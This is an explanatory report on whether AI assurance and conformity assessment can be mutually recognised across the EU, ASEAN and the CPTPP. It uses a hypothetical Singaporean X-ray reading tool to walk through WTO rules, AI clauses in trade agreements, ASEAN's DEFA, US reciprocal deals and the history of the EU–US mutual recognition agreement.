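# Can AI assurance and safety baselines be recognised across trade blocs with different data and cybersecurity rules?

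## What would an agreement on AI assurance consist of?

AI assurance is evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. Developers and outside bodies gather it through testing, audit, certification or documented self-assessment. Each government writes its own requirements, so an assessment that satisfies the authorities in one country usually has no legal force in another. Trade in telephones, medicines and machinery faced the same problem decades ago. Some governments responded with mutual recognition agreements (MRAs), under which each side accepts assessments made on the other side, within the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s general rules on trade barriers. The European Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the countries of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) now face this problem with AI.

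People in this field often confuse two meanings of "recognition". A country can accept a foreign assessor's work while holding the product to its own rules, or it can accept the foreign country's rules, which is a much bigger commitment.

A hypothetical firm in Singapore sells software that flags chest X-rays that may show tuberculosis, so that a radiologist sees those patients first. The firm also wants to sell it in Germany, Vietnam and Canada. Testing facilities in the destination country normally have to certify imported goods, even if the goods already hold a certificate from home, according to the European Commission's *EU launches tool to help exporters seize benefits of Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2023). With AI, the firm may also be unsure which standards and frameworks to follow and which assessors to hire, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025)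 found other firms were.

### From the rule to the market

A legislature or ministry writes the rule. For the X-ray reader, the rule might require only that it be accurate enough for its purpose. A standards body then works out what that means in practice. The European Commission's *Standards and conformity assessment* distinguishes the two by legal force: technical regulations are mandatory, while standards are voluntary specifications that help a manufacturer meet them. Harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies, blur this distinction a little. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference of a harmonised standard, a product that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the law.

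*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests what the standards for a product like this one could contain. General AI standards would define the tests but not sector-specific thresholds. A clinical profile would then set a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the software flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients that it does not flag) for a given range of disease prevalence.

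Next, a laboratory runs the software on images whose diagnosis doctors have already confirmed, and writes a test report. A conformity assessment body checks that report and the firm's other records against the rule, and issues a certificate if they comply. In the EU, a body that a member state has designated for this work is called a notified body. For some products the law requires no outside body, so the firm assesses itself, a procedure known as internal control, and signs a declaration.

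Assessors also need to be vouched for by accreditation bodies, which check their staff, methods and equipment. These bodies have formed international networks whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The two best known are those of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). According to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, WTO members have acknowledged that these arrangements can help assessments gain acceptance abroad. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, counts membership as one sign of capacity for cross-border cooperation. Membership is a weak sign for AI, because a national accreditation body can qualify by accrediting laboratories that test steel or blood.

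After products are sold, market surveillance authorities check them in use and can order a firm to withdraw them. These checks matter most where the firm has assessed its own product. The WTO (2017) lists a supplier's own declaration among the ways to accept foreign assessments, but notes that it often depends on adequate surveillance, substantial penalties for false statements and a working product liability law. Penalties may be hard to enforce across borders, for example when an authority in Hanoi tries to fine a company with no office in Vietnam.

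Software complicates this last stage because it changes. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act combines assessment before sale with later monitoring and reassessment of any "substantial modification". If the Singapore firm retrains its reader on new images, the old certificate may no longer describe the product on sale. The assessor and every foreign authority that relied on the certificate need to know about the change. An agreement on AI would have to provide for these notices, which an agreement on electric kettles could mostly leave out.

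### Steps of cooperation

Governments can cooperate at any point along this chain. The table lists the main options, from weakest to strongest, for the X-ray reader exported from Singapore to the EU.

| Step | What happens | What the EU regulator gives up | What the firm saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Officials share incident reports and test methods | Staff time and some confidentiality | Nothing directly |
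| Crosswalk | A table maps Singapore's requirements onto the EU's | Nothing, since the table has no legal effect | Some paperwork, because one document can serve twice |
| Acceptance of test results | An EU body uses a Singapore laboratory's measurements and makes its own decision | The right to insist on a repeat of the test | The second round of testing |
| Recognition of assessors | A Singapore body certifies the reader against EU rules | Direct control over who assesses | The assessment in Europe, though the reader must still meet EU rules |
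| Recognition of rules | A reader that meets Singapore's rules may go on sale in the EU | The power to hold these imports to EU requirements | The second assessment and any redesign for Europe |
| Harmonisation | Both sides adopt the same requirements | The freedom to change its rules alone | Separate versions of the product |

Faveri and colleagues use "regulatory interoperability" to mean intentional overlap and consistency between rules. The term is useful, but it covers both crosswalks and full harmonisation, so a firm that hears its markets are becoming "interoperable" learns very little about whether it must pay for another test.

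Recognising another bloc's assessors can lead to a different result from recognising its rules, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Singapore requires at least 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, while the EU worries more about missed cases and requires 95% sensitivity but only 80% specificity, accepting more false alarms. On its normal setting, the reader scores 92% for sensitivity and 91% for specificity, so it passes in Singapore but fails in the EU.

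If the EU recognises Singapore's assessors, the Singapore body still has to refuse the software a European certificate, because it applies the European thresholds. The firm can make the software more sensitive, so that it scores 96% and 83%, and the same body can then certify that version for Europe. The firm no longer needs a European assessor, but it has to maintain two versions because the European one would break the rule at home.

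If the EU recognises Singapore's rules, the original version can be sold in Germany unchanged. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, it would miss 8 cases and raise 891 false alarms, while the European version would miss 4 and raise 1,683. A European regulator would have to conclude that the original version serves its aims just as well, with four more missed cases but 792 fewer false alarms. That is a judgement about medicine and values, which the regulator can't make just by trusting Singapore's laboratories.

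Governments have rarely been willing to make such judgements across the board. In an OECD working paper, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) found only two cases of mutual recognition of rules: the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually deep economic integration and some common institutions. Trade ministers who announce "mutual recognition" nearly always mean an ordinary MRA, which is much more modest. The importing country accepts that certain foreign bodies are competent to test for its market, but keeps its own safety aims and procedures.

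Recognition of assessors takes several legal forms, which differ in who picks the assessor. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* explains that under a typical MRA, the exporting side designates its own bodies. Under the CPTPP, according to the UK government's *National Treatment of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, a body that wants to assess goods for another member's market applies to that member's accreditation or approval body, which must treat it on terms equivalent to those for domestic applicants. This gives the importing country more control but leaves more of the work to the assessor. A government can also recognise foreign results unilaterally, an option on the WTO's list, without negotiating a treaty.

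All of these forms share a limit that matters for AI. ECIPE, a Brussels trade policy think tank, points out that MRAs help when the destination market requires third-party assessment. Where it allows internal control, there is no outside certificate to recognise. The AI Act leaves many high-risk systems to internal control, so an MRA would do little to help foreign firms with those systems. The X-ray reader is a better candidate because medical-device law often requires an outside assessor.

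Harmonisation is at the top of the table, but it does not guarantee recognition. Two countries can adopt the same standard word for word and still each insist on their own test, so a firm has to pay to certify the same product twice. The strongest arrangements therefore combine common rules with recognition. Correia de Brito and colleagues call an MRA "enhanced" when the two sides align their rules before they sign. The European Commission lists a similar model for the EU's neighbours, who align their laws with the EU's and then conclude agreements on conformity assessment and the acceptance of industrial products.

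### Products, organisations and models

The assessments discussed so far have been of products. A buyer of AI may also receive assurance about the company and about the underlying model, and an agreement written for X-ray readers would not suit either kind.

The Singapore firm may hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. To grant it, an auditor looks at how the firm assigns responsibility, assesses risks and handles complaints, but does not measure how many cases of tuberculosis the software misses. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which reports a trial self-assessment of software that reads emotions from faces, states that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because the certificate covers a management system and the Act sets requirements for individual AI systems.

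Management certificates are still the easiest kind of assurance to carry across borders. Accreditation networks can support their recognition without a treaty, and customers can accept a foreign certificate whenever they trust it. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, existing management standards also contain many of the process duties that regulators want. A regulator could give a firm credit for those parts of its file and ask for new evidence on the software itself. The risk is that a government signs an agreement on management certificates and presents it as recognition of AI safety assessments.

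Now suppose the firm adds a feature that drafts the radiologist's report, built on another company's general-purpose language model. Assurance for such a model consists of evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as writing working code for a cyberattack. A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get round the developer's protections. Neither shows whether the drafted reports are correct, so a hospital would still need a test of the finished product.

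The AI Act covers general-purpose models and high-risk systems in separate chapters, and its notified bodies belong to the high-risk chapter. A mutual recognition agreement that consists of two lists of approved laboratories would therefore not work for general-purpose models, because the EU would have no notified bodies to list for them. An agreement on these models would more likely bind governments or their evaluation institutes, and it would have to settle who gets access to the model, which version they test, and who may see results that could help an attacker.

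Recognition of rules might come sooner for models than for products, at least inside one country. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that California, New York and Illinois let developers of the most capable models follow a qualifying federal standard instead of key state requirements. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. But the states had a motive that foreign governments lack. Morrison Foerster suggests that these clauses make a later federal law less likely to displace the state regimes altogether.

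### What kind of partner is a trade bloc?

A trade bloc is a group of countries bound by a regional trade agreement. The three that matter most here are not alike, although the term suggests similar bodies that could sign agreements with one another.

The EU has a common body of product law and can make trade treaties for all 27 member states. According to EUR-Lex's *Mutual recognition agreements*, the member states' governments, acting in the Council, issue negotiating directives, and the Commission negotiates the agreement. The agreement lists the authorised bodies on each side and sets up a joint committee for disputes and changes. A product certified by a notified body in one member state can be sold in all the others.

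The EU has already said that it wants such agreements for AI. Under the AI Act's preamble, quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 127* page, the Commission should pursue MRAs with other countries. Foreign bodies would have to meet the Act's own requirements, and the EU would first need an agreement with their country. The EU is offering to recognise foreign assessors, but the passage does not suggest that it might accept foreign AI rules.

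The CPTPP has twelve members: Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Sidhu advances Canada’s trade diversification and expands opportunities for Canadian businesses* (2026) puts Canada's partners in the agreement at close to 600 million consumers and nearly 15% of world output. The CPTPP has few institutions and no regulator for AI or anything else. A commission of the members' ministers takes the main decisions. Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) reported that members did not agree to open a support office until November 2026, when they approved a temporary one in Japan.

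CPTPP obligations apply between two countries only once the agreement is in effect between them. When the UK government updated its guidance in August 2025, the agreement was not yet in effect between Britain and either Canada or Mexico, so neither country had to treat British assessors like its own. The UK government's *The UK and the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* gives 22 June 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect between Britain and Mexico.

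ASEAN has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. It too has no common AI regulator, so recognition there would rest on national authorities. Four of its members (Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam) also belong to the CPTPP. Indonesia and the Philippines may follow, since the CPTPP agreed in November 2026 to open accession talks with them and with the United Arab Emirates. But that same month Costa Rica told the twelve CPTPP members that it would not sign its accession protocol, according to La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión*.

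These differences determine how many bodies the firm in Singapore has to deal with. Its local assessor could ask Vietnam's Bureau of Accreditation for approval, and then the Standards Council of Canada, but neither approval would count in the other country. To serve the whole CPTPP, the assessor would need approval in eleven foreign countries. Even then, software that a hospital uses over the internet might not be fully covered, because the UK guidance describes the system as one for goods. In the EU, a single approval would cover all 27 countries, but the assessor cannot get it. The European Commission listed the EU's MRA partners in 2023 as Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Because Singapore was not on the list, the firm would have to hire a notified body in the EU.

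Four of those seven partners are CPTPP members. The EU thus has working relations on conformity assessment with some individual CPTPP members, but not with the CPTPP as a whole. The *2026 CPTPP-EU Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), likewise comes from the European Union and the ministers and representatives of the separate CPTPP parties. An "EU–CPTPP agreement" on AI assurance would in practice be up to twelve agreements, perhaps with a common text.

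The United States and China belong to none of the three blocs, although World Trade Scanner's *12 Nation Trans Pacific Body Meets in London to Widen Membership Base* lists China among the applicants to the CPTPP. Their absence is a minor inconvenience for an X-ray reader from Singapore, but a serious one for the language model behind its report-writing feature. Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, and an agreement among the three blocs would leave out the governments best placed to inspect them.

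## What do trade agreements already commit countries to on AI?

Every member of the EU, ASEAN and the CPTPP belongs to the WTO, so all of them already have some duties towards foreign assessments under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). That agreement has governed product rules since 1995 and does not mention AI. Since 2020, governments have also been writing AI clauses into their trade agreements, but these clauses bind them less tightly than the TBT Agreement does.

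How strongly a provision binds a country depends largely on its verb. "Shall" creates a duty. "Shall endeavour" creates a duty to make an effort, which a government breaks only if it makes no real attempt. When the parties merely "recognise" that something is important, or "are encouraged" to do it, they take on no obligation to each other.

### WTO rules for goods

Five provisions of the TBT Agreement bear on whether one country has to accept another's standards, rules or assessments.

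| Article | Subject | Key words | What a member owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | International standards | "shall use them" as a basis for rules | A duty, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's aims |
| 2.7 | Foreign rules as equivalent | "shall give positive consideration" | A duty to consider, but not to accept |
| 6.1 | Results of foreign assessments | "shall ensure, whenever possible" | A duty to accept, if the member is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance |
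| 6.3 | Talks on mutual recognition | "are encouraged" | Nothing |
| 6.4 | Foreign assessors in domestic procedures | "are encouraged" | Nothing |

The EU lost a WTO case under Article 2.4 in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters. Peru catches a related fish in the Pacific, and an international food standard let sellers call that fish sardines too, as long as the label added a country, a region or the species. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, reasoning that a rule that contradicts an international standard can't be based on it. But it also put the burden of proof on the complaining country, which has to show that the standard would achieve the importer's aims.

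An AI exporter would find it hard to repeat Peru's success. A complaint like Peru's must be based on an international standard that covers the same subject as the disputed rule. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so it could not support a complaint about a rule on diagnostic accuracy. Even where a suitable standard exists, the importing government can argue that the standard is too weak to achieve its chosen level of safety.

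Article 2.7 covers recognising other countries' rules. In the invented X-ray example, if Singapore asked, the EU would have to consider seriously whether Singapore's lower sensitivity threshold fulfils European aims. It could then refuse on the ground that the software would miss too many patients.

Article 6.1 comes closest to a duty to recognise assessors' work. It requires members to accept the results of foreign procedures that differ from their own, but only "whenever possible" and only if the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as its own. The two governments may first need to discuss whether the foreign bodies are competent, which the article says accreditation can help show. The importing country may also limit its acceptance to bodies that the exporting government has designated. Two governments that settle all of this have more or less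 negotiated an MRA, which Article 6.3 encourages but does not require.

A government that thought its assessments had been unfairly refused could bring a WTO dispute. It would have to show that the other side had no good reason to doubt them, which is difficult because experts disagree about how to test AI. Even a win might not help much, because the losing government can stall the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019.

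The CPTPP adds a modest procedural duty for goods. A member that declines to accept the results of an assessment done in another member's territory, or to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement, must explain why if the other member asks. The Singapore firm would at least learn from Canada's explanation what a second application needs to contain.

The TBT Agreement also requires governments to notify one another of draft rules that may significantly affect trade and that depart from international standards, and to leave time for comments. The EU notified its proposed AI Act in November 2021, almost three years before the Act entered into force. Any WTO member can raise a "specific trade concern" about a draft or existing rule in the TBT Committee, which includes all members. Delegations use these discussions to ask about unclear definitions, short transition periods, departures from international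 standards and refusals to accept foreign test results. The committee can't order a member to change a law or accept a certificate. It is useful for AI mostly because it lets members raise complaints about duplicate testing while a rule is still a draft, when governments can act on them more easily.

### AI sold as a service

The TBT Agreement covers goods, but much AI is supplied as a service. If the Singapore firm installs its X-ray reader in a scanner and ships it to Hamburg, it is exporting a good. If a German hospital sends its images to a server in Singapore and gets back a list of urgent cases, the firm is arguably exporting a service, although the software and the risk to patients are the same. WTO members have never agreed on how to classify downloaded software.

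European law treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device however the customer receives it. This avoids the classification problem within Europe, but it does not settle which WTO agreement applies to trade in the software. The services agreement fits more naturally for a general-purpose language model that customers use over the internet.

Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) deals with recognition. It is weaker than the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) rules in one respect, because it does not oblige a member to recognise anything, even a foreign certificate that is as good as its own. A member "may" recognise requirements met or certificates granted in another country, either through an agreement or on its own initiative.

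GATS is stricter once a member has granted recognition. A member that signs a recognition agreement must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join it or to negotiate a comparable one. A member that recognises foreign certificates unilaterally must let other members show that theirs should be recognised too. It must not use recognition to discriminate between countries. So if the EU and Singapore agreed to recognise each other's assessments of AI services, the United States or China could ask for a chance to qualify. They would have no right to be accepted, but the EU could not turn them away simply because it had intended the agreement for friendly countries.

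Article VII of GATS covers the standards a country uses to authorise, license or certify the *suppliers* of a service. That fits doctors, accountants and perhaps an AI company with a management certificate. It fits a test of one version of a model much less well, because the test assesses the service rather than the firm. GATS is therefore best suited to recognising supplier certificates, which provide the least evidence of whether a given system is safe.

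GATS duties to open a market and to treat foreign firms like domestic ones also apply only in sectors a member has listed in its schedule. Many of these schedules date from the 1990s. No government wrote an entry such as "data processing services" with language models in mind, though lawyers can argue that it covers them.

### What the AI clauses require

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020 and South Korea joined in 2024, contains one of the earliest AI articles in a trade agreement. Later agreements borrowed heavily from it.

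In the first two paragraphs of Article 8.2, the parties "recognise" that the use of AI is spreading and that ethical and governance frameworks for it are important, and "acknowledge" the benefits of ultimately aligning those frameworks internationally. In the operative part, they "shall endeavour" to promote the adoption of frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible AI, and to take account of internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness.

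None of this concerns assessments, so Chile could adopt a framework inspired by the OECD's AI principles, refuse every test report from Singapore, and still fully keep its promise. The article might make recognition easier in the long run, since governments that start from the same principles may end up with similar rules. But principles such as fairness are so broad that two countries can follow them and still require quite different tests.

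Australia and Singapore used firmer wording in the digital economy agreement they signed in August 2020. Under Article 31, they "shall cooperate" on AI by sharing research and industry practices, promoting responsible use and encouraging commercial opportunities. This is a duty, although each country carries it out in line with its own policies. On governance frameworks, the wording is the weaker "shall endeavour".

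The same agreement's article on standards and conformity assessment for digital trade is more relevant to recognition than its AI article. The two governments acknowledge that mechanisms for accepting assessment results across borders can support the digital economy, but they leave the creation of any such mechanism to later talks.

The United Kingdom and Singapore followed in 2022 with a more detailed clause. Each side again agrees only to "endeavour", in this case to develop AI frameworks that take account of international guidelines and regulate according to risk, with the help of industry-led standards. If British and Singaporean regulators both work this way, they would probably ask for similar documents, which would make a crosswalk between their frameworks easier to write. Singapore's 2022 agreement with South Korea stays closer to the DEPA pattern. Singapore and the EU signed a digital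 trade agreement in May 2025, but their cooperation on AI is based mainly on a 2023 digital partnership, which is a non-binding political document.

The OECD's index of digital trade commitments gives each agreement 0 for no commitment on a subject, 0.5 for a non-binding one and 1 for a binding one. In the OECD's *Deepening and broadening digital trade integration from DEFA to the WTO*, the UK–Singapore agreement scores 0.5 on AI and the CPTPP scores 0. The OECD describes the UK–Singapore agreement as the most ambitious of its kind, so 0.5 is a fair measure of how far governments have been willing to go on AI. Both agreements go further on other digital subjects, scoring 1 for data flows and for limits on forced disclosure of source code.

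The CPTPP has no AI provisions, partly because of its age. Its electronic commerce chapter predates generative AI, as Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* points out, and the gap has led to calls for an update. Members could copy the DEPA wording on AI within weeks, but that would add nothing to what the CPTPP already provides on assessments of goods.

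By 2025, 16 trade agreements had provisions on AI, and Asia-Pacific economies accounted for 14 of them. ASEAN's new digital agreement adds at least one to both numbers. The ASEAN–China free trade agreement, which the two sides upgraded in October 2025, also provides for cooperation on AI, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Counting agreements overstates progress, though, because those with nearly identical "endeavour" clauses are counted separately.

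One argument for this soft language is that hardly any government had a law on AI in 2020, so a binding promise to accept foreign assessments would have covered tests that nobody had designed. Soft clauses also give officials a mandate to meet and compare drafts before national rules are final. These arguments weaken as AI laws come into force, because firms then face real assessments and an "endeavour" clause does not exempt them from any.

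### ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the group's first standalone and legally binding agreement on the digital economy. DEFA sets common rules for digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

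A binding treaty can contain clauses that require little, so the wording is crucial. The text of the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) was not public in July 2026, when ASEAN's lawyers were still checking it, according to *ASEANデジタル経済枠組み協定（DEFA）の意義* (Isono [磯野], 2026), a policy brief from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies. Officials' accounts from the signing list its subjects and benefits but give none of the wording. Outsiders know about the clauses mostly from the negotiating mandate, official statements and analysts who followed the talks.

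#### AI, cybersecurity and conformity assessment

Before the talks opened, ASEAN (2023) adopted a mandate that put AI under "cooperation on emerging topics". Negotiators were to set up mechanisms for regulatory cooperation so that standards and regulations could keep up with the technology. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, concluded in *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026) that the resulting provisions cover cooperation and the sharing of best practice but contain no binding obligations. JETRO's explanation was that most members had no AI regulation of their own, so there was little to enforce.

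JETRO made this assessment in November 2025, a year before the signing, so negotiators could have changed the clauses afterwards. They probably didn't change them much, because they had largely finished the AI provisions by October 2025, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. They had also largely finished those on cybersecurity, online safety, competition and the movement of skilled workers, while data flows, data protection, digital identity and payments took longer. The foundation infers that members settled the less sensitive subjects first, because they could agree on broad principles without affecting national regulators' powers. A clause requiring Vietnam to accept Singaporean AI certificates would have directly affected those powers, so it seems very unlikely that members agreed to one so early.

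Descriptions from the signing fit this reading. The list of benefits in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (Nuval, 2026) includes members' plans to use AI for innovation but does not mention testing or certification of AI.

The mandate's cybersecurity goals were better cooperation and a secure online environment. JETRO expected members to share information and help one another respond to incidents, but not to adopt common security standards. It also thought most practical cooperation would be bilateral, because members' capabilities differ so much. A Malaysian regulator who receives a Singaporean AI test report therefore can't assume that the laboratory or the software met a level of security that both countries had agreed on.

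The mandate's nine subjects do not include conformity assessment, but it did call for digital identities that members can mutually recognise. In June 2026 the British technology association techUK also expected a system for members to recognise one another's data protection frameworks, loosely modelled on the EU's decisions that a foreign country's privacy law is adequate (*ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, 2026). ASEAN's governments were apparently willing to negotiate recognition where it would help payments and data to move, but they did not extend it to AI.

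Business had no stronger model to offer either. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in the region, drew its proposed wording for DEFA from existing agreements such as DEPA and the CPTPP, neither of which has a clause on recognising AI assessments.

#### Moving at different speeds

DEFA lets members that are ready go ahead with a project while others join later, a practice known in the region as "ASEAN Minus X". Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that this means the group does not have to move at the pace of its slowest member, according to Cepeda. For example, he said, countries that want to ease data flows in a particular sector could do so together, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security.

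The same approach would suit AI assurance quite well. For instance, Singapore and Malaysia could agree to accept each other's test reports on medical imaging software, and Vietnam could join once it had its own laboratories. The firm with the X-ray reader would then avoid one round of testing in the region without waiting for all eleven members. However, the rule permits such a project but does not require it, and Gan named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as the likely priorities.

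The main dispute about DEFA is whether loose commitments can produce real integration. Isono reports a common view that DEFA will bind members less than DEPA does, but objects to judging it by that alone. In Isono's account, ASEAN tends to integrate by doing things first and tightening the rules later. For example, members agreed on model contract clauses for data transfers, and Singapore then issued guidance that changed how companies handle those transfers. Similarly, QR code payments have moved from links between two countries towards a regional system.

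The payments case is the better evidence because people use the resulting system. Central banks adopted a regional policy framework in 2019, and five countries signed a broader initiative in 2022 (Rafitrandi and Setiawan, 2026, *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question*). By mid-2025, cross-border QR payments across Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had totalled about $105 million. The system works, although that total is small for economies of this size.

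The payments project had two advantages that AI assurance lacks. Every country involved had a central bank with clear authority over payments, while responsibility for AI is often spread over several ministries. A failed payment is also noticed at once, whereas a poor AI assessment may go undetected until patients are harmed. Rafitrandi and Setiawan attribute the success in payments to institutions that ASEAN does not have in other parts of the digital economy. Their example supports Isono's general point, but it gives little reason to expect the same result for AI without regulators able to run the scheme.

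#### Disputes and entry into force

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected DEFA to depend more on training, gradual implementation and coordination between regulators than on formal dispute settlement. That would fit ASEAN's past practice, as its members have hardly used its long-standing formal procedure for disputes about its economic agreements. A tribunal would also have little to decide under an AI clause about cooperation.

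DEFA may take effect later than planned. Singapore's trade ministry announced that the agreement enters into force 180 days after signing, according to Cepeda, which works out at 13 May 2027. But some members have to complete domestic procedures. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld before the signing that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also expected ratification to take up the 180 days. It could take longer, since ASEAN's agreement on electronic commerce was signed in January 2019 and entered into force only in December 2021.

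Politicians' large projections for DEFA, including a digital economy worth $2 trillion by 2030, have little bearing on AI assurance. The OECD modelled three possible versions of the agreement and estimated that they would raise trade within ASEAN by 13%, 16% or 20%. The 13% version copies the CPTPP and has no AI commitment, the 16% version copies the UK–Singapore agreement, and the 20% version assumes binding commitments on every subject. In the OECD's index, AI carries a weight of 2.5%, against 10% each for data flows and the location of computing facilities. Making the AI commitment binding would therefore add only 1.25 of the roughly 30 percentage points that separate the 16% version's score from the 20% version's. The OECD also cautions that its trade estimates are likely to be upper bounds. Almost all of the projected gain would come from other subjects, so it gives ASEAN's governments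 little reason to hurry over AI.

### The American reciprocal agreements

The strongest language on accepting foreign assessments is in agreements that the United States negotiated under the threat of tariffs. Malaysia and Cambodia signed theirs on 26 October 2025, and Indonesia followed on 19 February 2026. The three countries agreed, among many other things, to admit certain American goods on the basis of American standards or certificates. In return they received lower American tariffs, but no promise that the United States would accept their standards or certificates.

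Indonesia's commitment on medical devices matters most for AI. In the July 2025 joint statement setting out the deal's terms, Indonesia agreed to accept certificates and earlier marketing authorisations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices and medicines. The FDA has authorised many devices that contain AI, including software that analyses medical images. An American competitor of the Singapore firm could therefore use its FDA authorisation in Indonesia, while the Singapore firm would have to go through the Indonesian procedure.

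The commitment goes further than recognising assessors, because Indonesia would be accepting American rules along with American assessments. The FDA decides under American law and according to American views about acceptable risk. Unlike in the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement, recognition would run only one way, and Indonesia would have no say in how the FDA changes its policy on software that developers update after approval.

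A small regulator might still benefit, because it could rely on a large agency's reviews and spend its own staff time monitoring products in use. Several countries already take the FDA's decisions into account without a treaty. Their regulators can stop doing so if they lose confidence in the FDA, but a treaty would make that much harder.

One-way acceptance may also conflict with WTO law. The TBT Agreement requires members to treat imports from one WTO member no less favourably than like products from another. Singapore, Japan or the EU could argue that their devices deserve the same easy entry if their regulators are as rigorous as the FDA. Indonesia could reply that it has examined the FDA's procedures but not theirs. A government that objected would be more likely to ask Indonesia for the same terms than to bring a WTO case.

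Malaysia also agreed to consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. If other governments proposed a binding agreement on AI assessments that American developers disliked, the United States could use this clause to argue against it before Malaysia signed. The duty to consult does not give the United States a veto, but Malaysia would take it seriously because it exports so much to the United States.

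The legal position of all three agreements is uncertain. None took effect on signature, because both sides must first complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. On 20 February 2026, one day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers law behind the "reciprocal" tariffs does not authorise tariffs at all. The ruling did not cancel the agreements, but it removed the legal basis for the tariffs that the three governments had made concessions to reduce, which gives them a reason to delay or renegotiate. The United States can still impose tariffs under other laws, so the three governments also have a reason not to abandon the agreements.

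No trade agreement examined here yet obliges a party to accept a foreign assessment of an AI system as such. A country can be obliged to accept a foreign assessment of a product that contains AI, either under a promise like Indonesia's, if it takes effect, or under Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement, once its own regulator is satisfied with the foreign procedure. There is no such duty, even a conditional one, for AI delivered as a service, including the general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

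## When has mutual recognition worked in other fields?

No government has yet had to honour a binding promise to accept foreign AI assessments, so the evidence on how such promises work out comes from telephones, boats, medicines, cars and aircraft. The best-documented case is the mutual recognition agreement (MRA) that the EU and the United States concluded in 1998 after four years of talks. It was the first major MRA to cover several sectors, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, and other governments soon copied it. European and American company heads had lobbied for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates put the savings at more than $1.5 billion.

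In most sectors, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* provided for each side to recognise the other's assessors. Under Article 4, neither side accepted the other's standards or regulations.

### The six annexes of 1998

| Annex | Planned transition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
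| Recreational craft | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation; the EU suspended its obligations in January 2003 |
| Medical devices | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Never in operation; defunct since 2003 |
| Drug manufacturing inspections | 3 years | Never fully in operation until an amended annex took effect in November 2017 |

Pelkmans and de Brito (2015) calculated in *Transatlantic MRAs* that the annexes that worked in the early years covered only about one-fifth of the export flows.

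Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device disturbs other devices' signals) were the easy sectors. Phones and routers have to connect across borders, so manufacturers increasingly built them to international standards, and laboratories on both sides knew the tests. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 American bodies to assess telecoms equipment and 43 to assess electromagnetic compatibility. But the EU began to accept a supplier's own declaration for telecoms equipment in 1998 and for electromagnetic compatibility in 2004, so American exporters often needed no outside assessment. The US standards institute, NIST, still supports both annexes.

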